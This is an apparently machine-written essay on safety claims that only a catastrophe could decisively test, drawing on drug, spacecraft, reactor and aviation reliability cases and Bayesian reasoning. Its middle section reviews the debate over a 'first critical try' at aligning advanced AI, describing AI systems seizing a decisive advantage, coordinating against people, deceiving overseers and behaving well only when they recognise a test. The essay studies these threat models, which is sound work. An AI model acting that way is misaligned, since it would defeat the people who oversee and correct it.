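# Safety claims whose decisive test would be the catastrophe itself

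## What would prove a safety claim right or wrong

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a given harm, or that the chance of its doing so is below a stated level. Engineers make such claims about reactors, aircraft and spacecraft, drug companies make them about medicines, and AI developers now make them about models already in use. Watching a machine is enough to check most statements about it, but some safety claims would be shown false only by the disaster everyone is trying to avoid. Evidence about those claims has to come from somewhere else, and nuclear engineers, statisticians and philosophers of science have argued for decades about how good it can be.

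Take two claims about an AI model:

1. This model scores above 90% on the test.
2. This model will not cause a catastrophe.

Anyone who doubts claim 1 can run the test, and repeat it, using some computing time. The claim is true if the model gets 93% of the questions right and false if it gets 84%. A *decisive outcome* is an event that would by itself settle, or all but settle, whether a claim is true. Either score would be a decisive outcome for claim 1. For claim 2, a catastrophe would be decisive because it would show the claim to be false, but no comparable event would show it to be true. A day on which the model causes no catastrophe is only weak evidence for the claim, because even a dangerous model would cause none on most days.

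A safety claim with a deadline, such as "This model will not cause a catastrophe before the end of the year", can be settled by 31 December. But the people deciding whether to release the model needed the answer in January, and by December they want to know about the following year. So they turn to *stand-in outcomes*, observable events that serve as evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened. Examples include a year of operation without an accident, a valve that sticks but does no damage, and a model's behaviour in a staged test. How strong this evidence is depends on how the event is connected with the catastrophe, and usually nobody has observed that connection either.

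### Once, late, and beyond repair

People who call a safety claim untestable may mean that the outcome happens only once, that it comes long after the decision, or that nobody can undo it. Real cases can have some of these problems without having all three.

A drug's effects can take decades to show. From 1940, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, researchers linked it in 1971, thirty-one years after the first prescriptions, to a rare cancer of the cervix and vagina in the daughters of women who had taken it. About 1 in 1,000 of those daughters developed the disease. Evidence about the risk is still coming in. White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*,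 counted about 1.8 times the expected number of cases at ages 60 to 64 among women born in the DES years, though the cases are so few that the true ratio could be close to one or above three. The harm appeared late and was irreversible for the women who fell ill, but a pattern could be detected because the drug's effects had played out across millions of pregnancies. The Food and Drug Administration then told doctors to stop giving the drug to pregnant women, so later patients benefited from what had been learned.

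The claim that Mars Polar Lander would land safely was settled within a day in December 1999, when the spacecraft fell silent on reaching Mars. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team thought the most probable cause was a false touchdown signal, produced as the legs unfolded during the descent, which made the lander shut its engines off too early. Thomas Young, the team's chairman, told Congress in his *Testimony* that nobody could be certain without data from the descent. A decisive outcome can therefore show that something failed without showing why. NASA could not recover the spacecraft, but it could try again. It landed Phoenix on Mars on 25 May 2008, with much of the hardware taken from a lander meant for 2001, as NASA's *Zealots and Skeptics* (2013) recounts. Each spacecraft gets only one landing, but the programme can make as many attempts as its budget allows, so people can calculate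 its failure rate. Before Phoenix arrived, NASA (2008) reported that fewer than half of earlier lander missions had reached the surface safely.

A reactor meltdown is harder to classify. It ruins the plant for good and may make the land around it unusable for generations, but it need not come late, and it can happen more than once. Cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, and each time engineers elsewhere changed their own reactors. Meltdowns could therefore serve as repeated trials, but people have good reason to refuse them because the damage is so great. The German nuclear physicist Wolf Häfele made this argument in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), an essay on the public quarrel over nuclear power. He observed that engineers ordinarily make machines safer by trial and error, but that this is unacceptable with reactors because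 the consequences would be too large for any country to absorb.

Human extinction can happen only once and cannot be undone, and its timing makes little difference to what anyone learns. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) distinguishes endurable disasters, from which the victims can recover, from terminal ones, and concludes that for a disaster both terminal and global "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". A footnote adds that only a fool would bet on extinction, since nobody could collect whichever way the bet went. Some writers put the loss of control over a very capable AI in the same class. Less severe events may still provide evidence about such risks. Bostrom notes that smaller meteors have struck the Earth and that their record helps estimate the chance of a species-destroying one, but most of the serious risks on his list have no such precedent.

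The first of the three features weakens the evidence most. Lateness delays the answer, and irreversibility means that any harm done in getting it can't be undone, but when there are many drugs, probes or reactors, people can still count how many fail.

### Never, and hardly ever

So far "safe" has covered two different statements, and they stand in different relations to an accident:

(N) The system will not cause the accident.

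(P) The probability that the system causes the accident in any one year is below *p*.

In conversation, people switch between N and P as if they were the same claim. One accident refutes N, but no single accident strictly refutes P, however small *p* is. An event with a probability of one in a million per year can still happen in the first year.

This is an old problem in the philosophy of science, and it was awkward for Karl Popper, who held that a scientific statement must be one that observation could contradict. Suppose a coin is estimated to fall heads half the time, but it falls heads on every toss in a long run. Everyone will drop the estimate. But Popper (1959) conceded in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that the run does not contradict it, because the estimate gives every finite run of heads a probability above zero. Scientists can reject a probability statement only "practically",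 by deciding to treat sufficiently improbable events as ruled out. Popper saw that this raises the question of where the line should go and who has the right to draw it.

How improbable a result must be before one rejects an estimate matters more for accidents than for coins, because one can keep tossing a coin until the result passes any reasonable threshold. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen directed for the American nuclear regulator, gave a median estimate of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a core melt in a light-water reactor, the most common type. The core at Three Mile Island melted when such reactors had run for only about 700 reactor-years in all. If the estimate was right, the chance of a melt that early was between 3% and 4%. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, did not think this was improbable enough to reject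 the estimate. He pointed out in *Science and Its Limits*, a chapter on the regulation of rare hazards, that the plant differed from the reactors Rasmussen had analysed, and that in retrospect one could explain away most of the discrepancy. He may have been right, but the case shows that experts could go on defending the estimate even after the accident had happened in full view.

### What one year can teach

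If an accident cannot strictly refute P and a quiet year cannot prove it, either can still change how far a reasonable person should believe it. Probability theory gives the amount. The probability that someone gives to a claim before a new piece of evidence is the *prior*, and the probability after it is the *posterior*. What takes one to the other is the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. In terms of odds the rule is a single multiplication:

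posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the builders of a plant put the risk of a certain accident at one in a million per year, and a critic puts it at one in a hundred. An observer who has no idea which is right starts with a prior of 50% for each. The plant then runs for a year.

The accident is 10,000 times as likely on the critic's estimate (0.01) as on the builders' (0.000001). If it happens, the observer's probability that the builders are right falls from 50% to about 0.01%. They may still be right, but in practice the accident would settle the question for nearly everyone. Even an observer who began at 99 to 1 in favour of the builders would now be at about 100 to 1 against them.

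If the year passes without an accident, the observer compares the two probabilities of that outcome, 0.999999 and 0.99. The ratio is about 1.01 to 1 in favour of the builders, so the observer's probability that they are right rises from 50% to 50.25%. Offsetting the evidence from a single accident would take about 917 accident-free years.

The result is lopsided because the builders and the critic disagree by a factor of ten thousand about the chance of an accident but agree almost completely that a given year will pass without one. An observation that both sides expected does little to decide between them. This is the root of the difficulty with safety claims of this kind, since the strong evidence would come from a catastrophe, and each year without one adds very little. The problem is worst for builders whose estimate is correct, because the accident will almost certainly never come in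 their lifetimes and operation can support their estimate only in these small increments.

But how much a quiet year counts for the builders depends on the critic's estimate of the risk, and higher estimates are easier to test. If the critic had put the risk at one in two each year, each quiet year would count about 2 to 1 for the builders, and ten of them about 1,000 to 1. A single trial can refute a critic who is certain of catastrophe. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere, which Bostrom counts as the first man-made existential risk. The test immediately refuted anyone who was certain it would, but a critic who put the risk at one per cent per explosion would have learned very little from it.

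Actual reactor figures follow the same pattern as the invented ones but are less extreme. After Three Mile Island, by Weinberg's count, the world's light-water reactors ran for about 1,500 reactor-years without another melted core. One critic had suggested a melt rate as high as one in 1,000 reactor-years. The chance of going that long without a melt was 22% at the critic's rate and about 93% at Rasmussen's, so the record favoured Rasmussen by roughly 4 to 1. One more melt would by itself have favoured the critic by 20 to 1.

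### Weinberg's trans-science

More than a decade earlier, Weinberg (1972) had given the difficulty a name in *Science and Trans-Science*. He called questions *trans-scientific* if they are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. One of his main examples was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate it by drawing a tree of the ways in which components might fail, taking each component's failure rate from tests, and combining the rates. The result may be about one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg found such a figure suspect because it was so small and because nobody could prove that the tree contained every way of failing. Nobody could check it directly either, since that would mean building, say, 1,000 reactors, running them for 10,000 years and recording what happened.

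Even this experiment would not determine the accident rate precisely, whether it produced no accidents or one. It comes to ten million reactor-years, in which we would expect one accident if the estimate were exactly right, with about a 37% chance of seeing none. In Weinberg's other well-known example, a direct test is similarly impractical. An experimenter would need about eight billion mice to find out, with 95% confidence, whether 150 millirems of radiation (roughly the yearly dose that standards then allowed for groups of the public) raises the mutation rate in mice by half of one per cent.

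Weinberg thought science could answer some questions about reactor accidents but not others. Experts agreed, and could show why, that there would be a catastrophe if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed at the moment its turbine tripped and nothing else intervened. Whether all the rods could ever fail together was trans-scientific, meaning beyond science to answer, and equally qualified people disagreed about it. A safety claim about a rare disaster usually contains both kinds of question, and people can easily mistake confidence about what would follow from a failure for confidence that the failure will not occur.

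Weinberg also applied his term to the behaviour of particular individuals, which he thought too variable to predict, and to choices among scientific priorities, which depend on values. The physicist Harvey Brooks objected, in a letter to the journal *Minerva* under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The objection is a good one, and it divides the disasters discussed above. The meltdown rate is at least partly a question of the second kind, because reactor-years accumulate. Weinberg himself later wrote that time "annihilates uncertainty" in estimates of accident probability. It does so slowly, because direct testing for very low failure rates takes longer than anyone has, and only while the reactors stay much the same. No such record can accumulate for extinction, because nobody would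 survive to count it.

Häfele argued that testing a reactor's parts cannot settle whether the whole plant is safe. Engineers test pressure vessels, pumps and control rods separately, but to reason from the parts to the plant they must assume how the parts will interact, and that assumption may be wrong. So they test larger and larger assemblies. The larger the assembly, the more the result depends on the conditions on the day, until a full-scale test shows only that a given device worked at a given time and place. Häfele concluded that arguments about the last remnant of risk must stay inconclusive, and he thought this partly explained the strangeness of the public debate.

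Designers still had to build reactors in the meantime. American reactors of the period had multiple layers of safety systems. Weinberg reported that, until shortly before he wrote, Soviet engineers had built their pressurised-water reactors without containment shells, the heavy structures that hold in radioactive material if the reactor fails. They believed that their cooling systems were so rugged that the accident in question was not credible, and that a bad enough accident would breach the shell anyway. By 1972 they had reconsidered, and the newer Soviet pressurised-water reactors had shells. Weinberg thought the American emphasis on safety was an advantage, but he could not tell how much the American debate had influenced the Soviet change.

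## The argument that there is only one try

Engineers put a containment shell around a reactor in case their other precautions fail. Some writers on AI think that no such backstop could hold a sufficiently capable AI system, because a system that turned against its makers could also defeat whatever they had built to contain it. The makers would then have to get the system right the first time. The best-known advocate of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and his critics disagree even about what the argument is, so it helps to separate its steps:

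1. Beyond some level of capability, nobody could correct an AI system's failure.
2. People will have to rely on the claim that a system is safe as soon as it reaches that level.
3. All the evidence they have by then comes from systems below that level.
4. Systems above the level differ so much from systems below it that this evidence does not transfer sufficiently.

Therefore people must accept or reject the safety claim without its decisive outcome, and without an adequate substitute for it.

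*Transfer* is the degree to which evidence from safe conditions holds in the dangerous conditions the claim is about. A task is a *one-try problem* if a serious enough failure removes the chance to try again.

Premises 1 to 3 show only that people must decide without knowing the decisive outcome. People do that all the time, often with good reason to be confident. The argument needs premise 4 to show that they would lack an adequate substitute for that knowledge. Someone can therefore agree that making very capable AI safe is a one-try problem and still expect the try to succeed.

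### Yudkowsky's statements of 2022 and 2026

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Its third item concerns *alignment*, the task of giving an AI system aims that its makers find acceptable. He wrote that they must succeed on the "first critical try" at running a dangerously intelligent system, because if they fail, everyone dies and nobody can learn from the mistake. One of his examples of such a system was an AI that could break into enough computers to build a successor smarter than itself. He acknowledged that weaker systems would provide "all sorts of information beforehand".

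Yudkowsky thought that declining to run such a system would only delay the danger, because chips and knowledge spread. He expected five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. A developer who kept to weak, harmless systems would not stop the others.

His doubts about transfer came from how developers train AI models. They run the model, score what it does and adjust it so that it scores better. They cannot do this with behaviour that would kill the people scoring it. So they must train the model where failure is harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where failure would be deadly.

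Some faults might not exist at the safe level. A model cannot fool its makers by pretending to be well behaved until it is clever enough to see the point of pretending. Yudkowsky guessed that this fault would appear about halfway through the sequence of faults in a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), so about half of them would arise after good behaviour had stopped being trustworthy evidence. Researchers could try to produce the later faults early, in a laboratory. For that to work, they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them, and find remedies that still worked when the real ones arrived.

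He did not think alignment was impossible, and he set a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He expected people to find out which ideas worked if they had a century and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky restated the argument on 4 May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He complained that people took "one shot" to mean that everything would happen in an instant, or that nobody could learn anything from earlier systems. He suggested "the Irretrievability Problem" as a name that would be harder to misread, and illustrated the problem with two spacecraft and a line of forts.

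NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. Its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio so that faults they had not foreseen could be fixed. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to manage the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The antenna then pointed the wrong way, so the lander could not receive a correction. Yudkowsky drew the lesson that being able to repair a distant machine remotely is not the same as being able to walk up to it and fix it, because the means of remote repair can itself fail. The example supports premise 1, since an off switch or a monitoring system could fail in the same way.

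NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in 1993 after 330 days in flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess was that propellant vapour had leaked past a valve, built up during the flight, and exploded when the propulsion system came back into use. NASA had experience of earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics extremely well, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. Yudkowsky used this example to argue for premise 4. He granted that NASA had learned a good deal from the earlier probes, and that this one might have failed sooner without those lessons, but NASA had not learned enough to get it to Mars.

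France began the Maginot Line, a chain of forts on its eastern border, in 1929. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes, a forest that French commanders had expected to delay it for at least three days and probably a week. France fell, and it could not go back to 1929 and build the forts differently. Yudkowsky used the defeat to answer several objections. France could lose many skirmishes without losing the war, but it still had only one try at the war. The invasion was gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but it left no time to build new defences. French generals had learned from the First World War, but some of those lessons made them confident of things that were false, so experience can mislead people as well as fail to help them.

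These examples work better as illustrations than as evidence, because Yudkowsky picked them for having failed. They show that careful people sometimes fail at one-try problems, but not how often. Viking 1 had already worked for six years before it failed. NASA lost the Mars Observer but could send other probes, and Yudkowsky said the mission was a single try only for the people who had staked their careers on it. A reader pointed out in the comments that Germany also had only one try at invading France, and its plan succeeded. A war usually has a winner, so having only one try cannot by itself make failure likely.

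### Could anyone correct the failure?

Between Yudkowsky's two statements, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the idea in *On First Critical Tries in AI Alignment*. He pointed out that people make critical tries all the time, because anyone who acts on an assumption that would be disastrous if false is making a critical try with respect to that assumption. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water assumes it is not poisoned and would not live to learn from being wrong, but nobody worries about this because shops hardly ever sell poisoned water. Similarly, a small experiment near a supervolcano could in principle set off an eruption that ends humanity, but the fact that nobody could undo it is no great cause for concern if existing evidence makes it extremely unlikely. The one-try argument is worrying only if there is some reason to think that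 failure is reasonably likely.

Carlsmith then asked what would put an AI's failure beyond correction. His answer uses the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tries. He distinguished four ways in which AI systems might have it:

| Who has the advantage | What they could do | What a catastrophe would take |
|---|---|---|
| One system | Take over without help from any other AI | This one system tries |
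| A group that can coordinate | Take over by acting together | All of them try, and they coordinate |
| Many systems, over a short period | Disempower humanity by each seeking power, with no coordination | They all do so at nearly the same time |
| Many systems, over a long period | The same, but spread over a longer time | They all do so, and people fail to correct the early cases before the later ones |

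Carlsmith thought people could prevent any single system from ever gaining the advantage, and should try to. The rest of the world would have to stay strong enough to defeat an attempt by any one system. But the defences would probably include other AI systems. A company may need a superhuman AI to guard its network against a superhuman AI hacker, and defending against an army of machines may require another such army. People would then depend on these systems not to join forces. They might prevent this by stopping the systems from communicating privately, but Carlsmith expected that to be difficult with systems much more intelligent than people.

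Preventing the systems from communicating would not be enough if they could do fatal damage by acting separately. A war or a natural disaster might give many of them a reason to seize power in the same week. If the attempts came six months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with one before the next began.

So premise 1 still holds, but in a looser form than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. Carlsmith thought it likely that some set of AI systems would eventually hold such an advantage if development continued unabated. He didn't think there had to be a sharp threshold. Each generation of systems might have a somewhat better chance of taking over than the one before, and people might not know when the critical try was under way. One benefit of a gradual rise is that a system with a poor chance might try anyway and fail, and people could learn from catching it.

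Yudkowsky responded to proposals that AI systems should police one another by arguing that if the scheme fails, everyone dies and nobody can try again. He compared such schemes to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up but do not remove its weight. He is right to the extent that a balance of power among AI systems would be part of the one try and would not add a second. But passengers board aeroplanes because the wings are very unlikely to fail, and we cannot infer from the comparison how likely the balance of power is to fail.

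### How many tries, and how critical

Premise 2 is that people will have to rely on the safety claim at the dangerous level. But they have some control over how much depends on it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that both "first" and "critical" are matters of degree. A try is first to the extent that it differs from earlier tries in ways that matter, and it is critical if its failure would be unacceptable. The first rocket to reach orbit entered conditions that no earlier rocket had met. When a space capsule flies to a space station after ten successful flights by identical capsules, only the astronauts are new, and that difference should not matter.

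People can therefore make a deployment less of a first try by testing very similar systems in very similar situations, and less critical by adding redundant layers of monitoring or giving AI systems incentives to cooperate. Better ways of reading a model's internal workings might expose a failure in time to keep it from being fatal. One sceptic replied that a company that found such a problem would carry on anyway for fear of its rivals. That is a prediction about companies, and it could be right even if the detection worked perfectly.

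Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky on the main point but thought the phrase "one try" was too optimistic. He expected several first critical tries, because each generation of AI would help build the next, and an aligned generation might produce a misaligned successor. If two independent tries each have a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 5 in 9.

Even if the risk falls with each try, a long series of tries can still be almost certain to end in failure. If the chance of failure is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the chance of getting through the first 99 is only 1 in 100, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of getting through never drops below one half, however many tries there are. People therefore need the risk to fall quickly as well as steadily, unless the series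 of critical tries ends. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, expects it to end after a finite number of rounds, either because a catastrophe occurs or because people hand over to AI systems that can properly manage whatever comes next.

Premise 3, that all the earlier evidence comes from below the dangerous level, is close to true by definition. If that level is the point beyond which nobody can correct a failure, people can collect evidence from above it only after taking the risk. But a system's danger depends on its circumstances as well as its intelligence, and developers can test a powerful model while it is confined and has no access to anything important. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that this would not be safe with a system substantially smarter than its operators, because it could manipulate the people who read its outputs. With less intelligent systems, developers can collect evidence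 from the same model they plan to release. They must then ask whether it will behave the same way when it has more power, which is again a question about transfer.

A developer can also argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, rather than rely on its good intentions. Carlsmith pointed out that this is a critical try as well. If the developer has underestimated the model's abilities, the mistake may be just as hard to correct.

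### Learning something and learning enough

People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. He wrote that engineers generally manage this by working in lower-stakes conditions that are similar enough to the real thing to make them suitably confident. He thought the core of the worry about AI was the belief that nobody can do this with AI systems, and he noted that this belief is separate from the claim that people have to succeed on the first critical try.

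Two problems described in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay allow practice but only one failure. Practice is worth far more in the first, because its lessons are more likely to apply to the real attempt. Suppose that a large asteroid will hit the Earth in some decades' time, and that humanity gets no other chance if the last attempt to deflect it fails. Engineers could practise for years on harmless asteroids far away, and what they learned would almost certainly carry over, since large and small rocks obey the same mechanics. Now suppose that someone fears that a bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth of that size, then one two-tenths of that size, would offer little reassurance if the tests showed only that the smaller bombs did not ignite it. The tests would need to measure something in the small explosions that bears on what happens in the large one.

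In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He said Eliezer Yudkowsky often moved from this to the claim that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand, and he rejected that claim. He wrote that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they could not yet answer, and standards for understanding a model's inner workings that they could not yet meet. He argued that they could make progress on all of these before any system was dangerous.

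Christiano also disputed the idea of a great leap from weak systems to strong ones. He argued that developers will keep training their systems as the systems become more intelligent, so good behaviour need not survive one drastic change. Deception can hide other faults, but he thought that researchers could study deception in advance. They would die if they failed to solve it, and solving it would let them observe the other faults and work on them. The later appearance of half the faults therefore does not much change the overall chance of success. This answers the argument from the order of the faults only if researchers can tell that they have solved deception, since a model that still deceives them may look the same as one that has stopped.

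Christiano also made some large concessions. Engineers usually fix technology because its failures force them to, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Events may not force them to solve it until too late, and they will have no clear evidence of which small-scale experiments resemble the real danger. He concluded that this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science. However, working out which experiments resemble the real danger is a scientific problem, and it is the subject of premise 4.

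Marks had reached similar views independently as a graduate student in mathematics. In a 2022 reply to Christiano, he wrote that talk of a first critical try "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries". He thought AI systems might begin to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch the deception and improve their methods. In 2026, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, he argued that each level of capability carries some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and that work done with weaker systems can change that chance substantially. This work includes experiments on alignment, strengthening the world's defences, and using weaker AI systems to do some of the research. How much it helps depends on how much time is available, how well people use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

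Yudkowsky denied having claimed that people could learn nothing in advance. His complaint about the Mars Observer was that NASA had not learned *enough*, and a defender in the comments treated this as the central issue in the dispute. If a painter asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question, because she needs to know how much.

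The critics could accept all of this and still be unpersuaded. If the question is how much carries over, an argument for premise 4 has to give some idea of the amount. One commenter wrote that the essay contained nothing that could settle this for AI, and Marks agreed that it had not changed his estimate. In his view, Yudkowsky often points out ways work on weaker systems could prove useless, but seldom engages with the most plausible reasons for expecting it to be useful.

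In the essay, Yudkowsky argued that going from AI systems that cannot kill everyone to systems that can is a much bigger change than going from a test chamber on Earth to outer space, and that people understand how AI works far less well than NASA understood the conditions in space. On his argument, if the smaller gap was enough to destroy the Mars Observer, the larger one should be enough to defeat the AI companies. The comparison gives some reason for pessimism, but not a probability. Other spacecraft crossed the same gap and worked, and the amount of change matters less than whether any of the changes affects the property in question. Yudkowsky's defender thought that one such change would probably be fatal, and that optimists must be assuming either that it would take many such changes to cause a catastrophe or that few will occur.

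### A test that the subject can recognise

A better argument for premise 4 is that a capable AI model, unlike a rocket, may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently outside it. As Yudkowsky put it, nobody can find out whether a man can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending him ten, because the same man can work out when stealing would be worth his while. Kokotajlo made the same point about engineering. A dummy with the mass of a human body can stand in for an astronaut because the rocket behaves the same way with either aboard.

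The odds rule shows how much this weakens the evidence from a test. If a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes with probability *q*, each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1/*q*. When the test transfers well and *q* is 0.1, a pass multiplies those odds by 10, but when *q* is 0.99, it multiplies them by only about 1.01.

Repeating a weak test adds evidence of safety only if a dangerous model that passes once might fail later. If a dangerous model has an independent 1% chance of failing each of 100 tests, it passes them all 37% of the time, and a clean record favours safety by about 2.7 to 1. But suppose instead that 99 out of 100 dangerous models recognise every test and behave well in all of them, while the remaining one fails the first. A single test still catches 1% of dangerous models, but 100 clean results favour safety by only about 1.01 to 1, the same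 as one clean result, because whatever allowed a model to pass the first test also allowed it to pass the rest.

This is why more test results may not bring the two sides closer to agreement. Christiano and Marks expect weaker models to be poor at hiding their faults, so that tests on them are informative and researchers can improve their methods before models get better at hiding. Yudkowsky expects *q* to be close to one for any truly dangerous system.

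*AGI Ruin* warned of a drastic shift between lower and higher levels of intelligence. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* replied that the methods that aligned OpenAI's GPT-3 don't need to work on its much later GPT-5.4, as long as the methods used on each model can handle the step to the next. This is Christiano's argument against the great leap, applied to a series of actual models.

One objector answered that small steps are reassuring only while the model is not working against its overseers. If the overseers need time to update their defences after each increase in the model's intelligence, a single increase may be enough for it to defeat them. Another argued that Anthropic's methods for finding out whether its models have consistent bad aims depend largely on the models being too weak to conceal them, and that this weakness was becoming less reliable as the models improved. If that is right,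 the smooth record from GPT-3 onwards gives little support to optimism about the later steps, because transfer could be good from each model to the next for years and then decline once a model could hide its aims.

### What would bear on premise 4

Most of the dispute therefore depends on a quantity that nobody has measured. Even good safety work might not make the answer obvious. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* warns that people may find it hard to know whether they have reduced the risk. Some observations would still favour one side over the other.

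Before training a new model, researchers could write down how they expect it to behave, based on evidence from weaker ones, and then check. A long run of correct predictions would suggest that transfer is good, at least over steps of that size. A serious fault in a stronger model would count against the optimists if tests on weaker models had given no hint of it. Marks's hopes rest partly on clumsy deception appearing before skilful deception, so each clear case of a model trying to deceive its overseers and doing it badly is some evidence for his view, even though it is also bad news about the model.

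Evidence could also come from comparing how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested with how it behaves when it does not. If it behaves similarly in both cases, *q* is probably lower than Yudkowsky fears. A method that detected hidden aims in models known to be capable of hiding them would be stronger evidence, because an inability to hide aims could not explain the method's success.

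All of these measurements would come from systems whose failures people could still correct. Applying them to a system whose failures they could not correct means assuming that the last step resembles the earlier ones. It may resemble them in raw capability, if progress is as gradual as Christiano expects. But at that point a model that wanted power would, for the first time, have a good chance of getting and keeping it. Researchers can only try to make earlier models believe that they are in that position.

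## What an accident-free record can show

People who defend a safety claim often appeal to an *accident-free record*, a period of operation or testing in which the harm in question did not occur. The odds rule gives the weight of such a record when two sides hold rival estimates of the risk. Engineers more often have a single target and want to know how long a system must run without failing before they can say it meets that target. For the strictest targets, nobody can wait that long, so most of the confidence must come from something other than the record.

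### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and that one trial has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester can ask how large *p* would have to be for a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

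*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a machine completes n trials without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the machine fails less than once in 100 trials therefore takes 300 clean trials, and showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

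As Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), "95% confidence" here means that a machine worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the clean record. This differs from the probability that the machine is good enough, which also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

Aviation regulators in America and Europe require catastrophic failures to be so improbable that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing that a new flight-control computer meets the target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

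The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering the failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours. If the fleet flies all of them without the failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures in 100 million hours, which is thirty times the target. Even a perfect record over the fleet's whole life could therefore not show that the aircraft had met the target.

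Butler and Finelli of NASA published a similar result in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten.

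Repairing each fault as it is found and projecting the improvement forward does not remove the need for very long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. As testers removed one program's first six bugs, its chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% to below 0.1%. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long period without failure.

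Less demanding targets can be tested. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the targets for two protection systems at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The software that protects the reactor was allowed to fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and a separate hardwired system on 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, checking these targets takes 3,000 and 30,000 clean tests. If the two systems fail independently, both would fail together on 1 demand in 10 million. Checking that joint figure directly would take 30 million clean tests.

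### Starting from ignorance

The rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate, but someone about to board an aircraft wants to know the chance that it will get through the flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this for an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

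One way to get this result is to treat every constant failure rate λ as equally likely before the run. A system with rate λ has a chance of e^(−λ*t*₀) of lasting *t*₀ hours, so after a clean run of that length, each rate is weighted by e^(−λ*t*₀). The chance of lasting *t* hours more is e^(−λ*t*). Its weighted average is the integral of e^(−λ(*t*₀ + *t*)) over λ, which is 1/(*t*₀ + *t*), divided by the integral of e^(−λ*t*₀), which is 1/*t*₀. This gives *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

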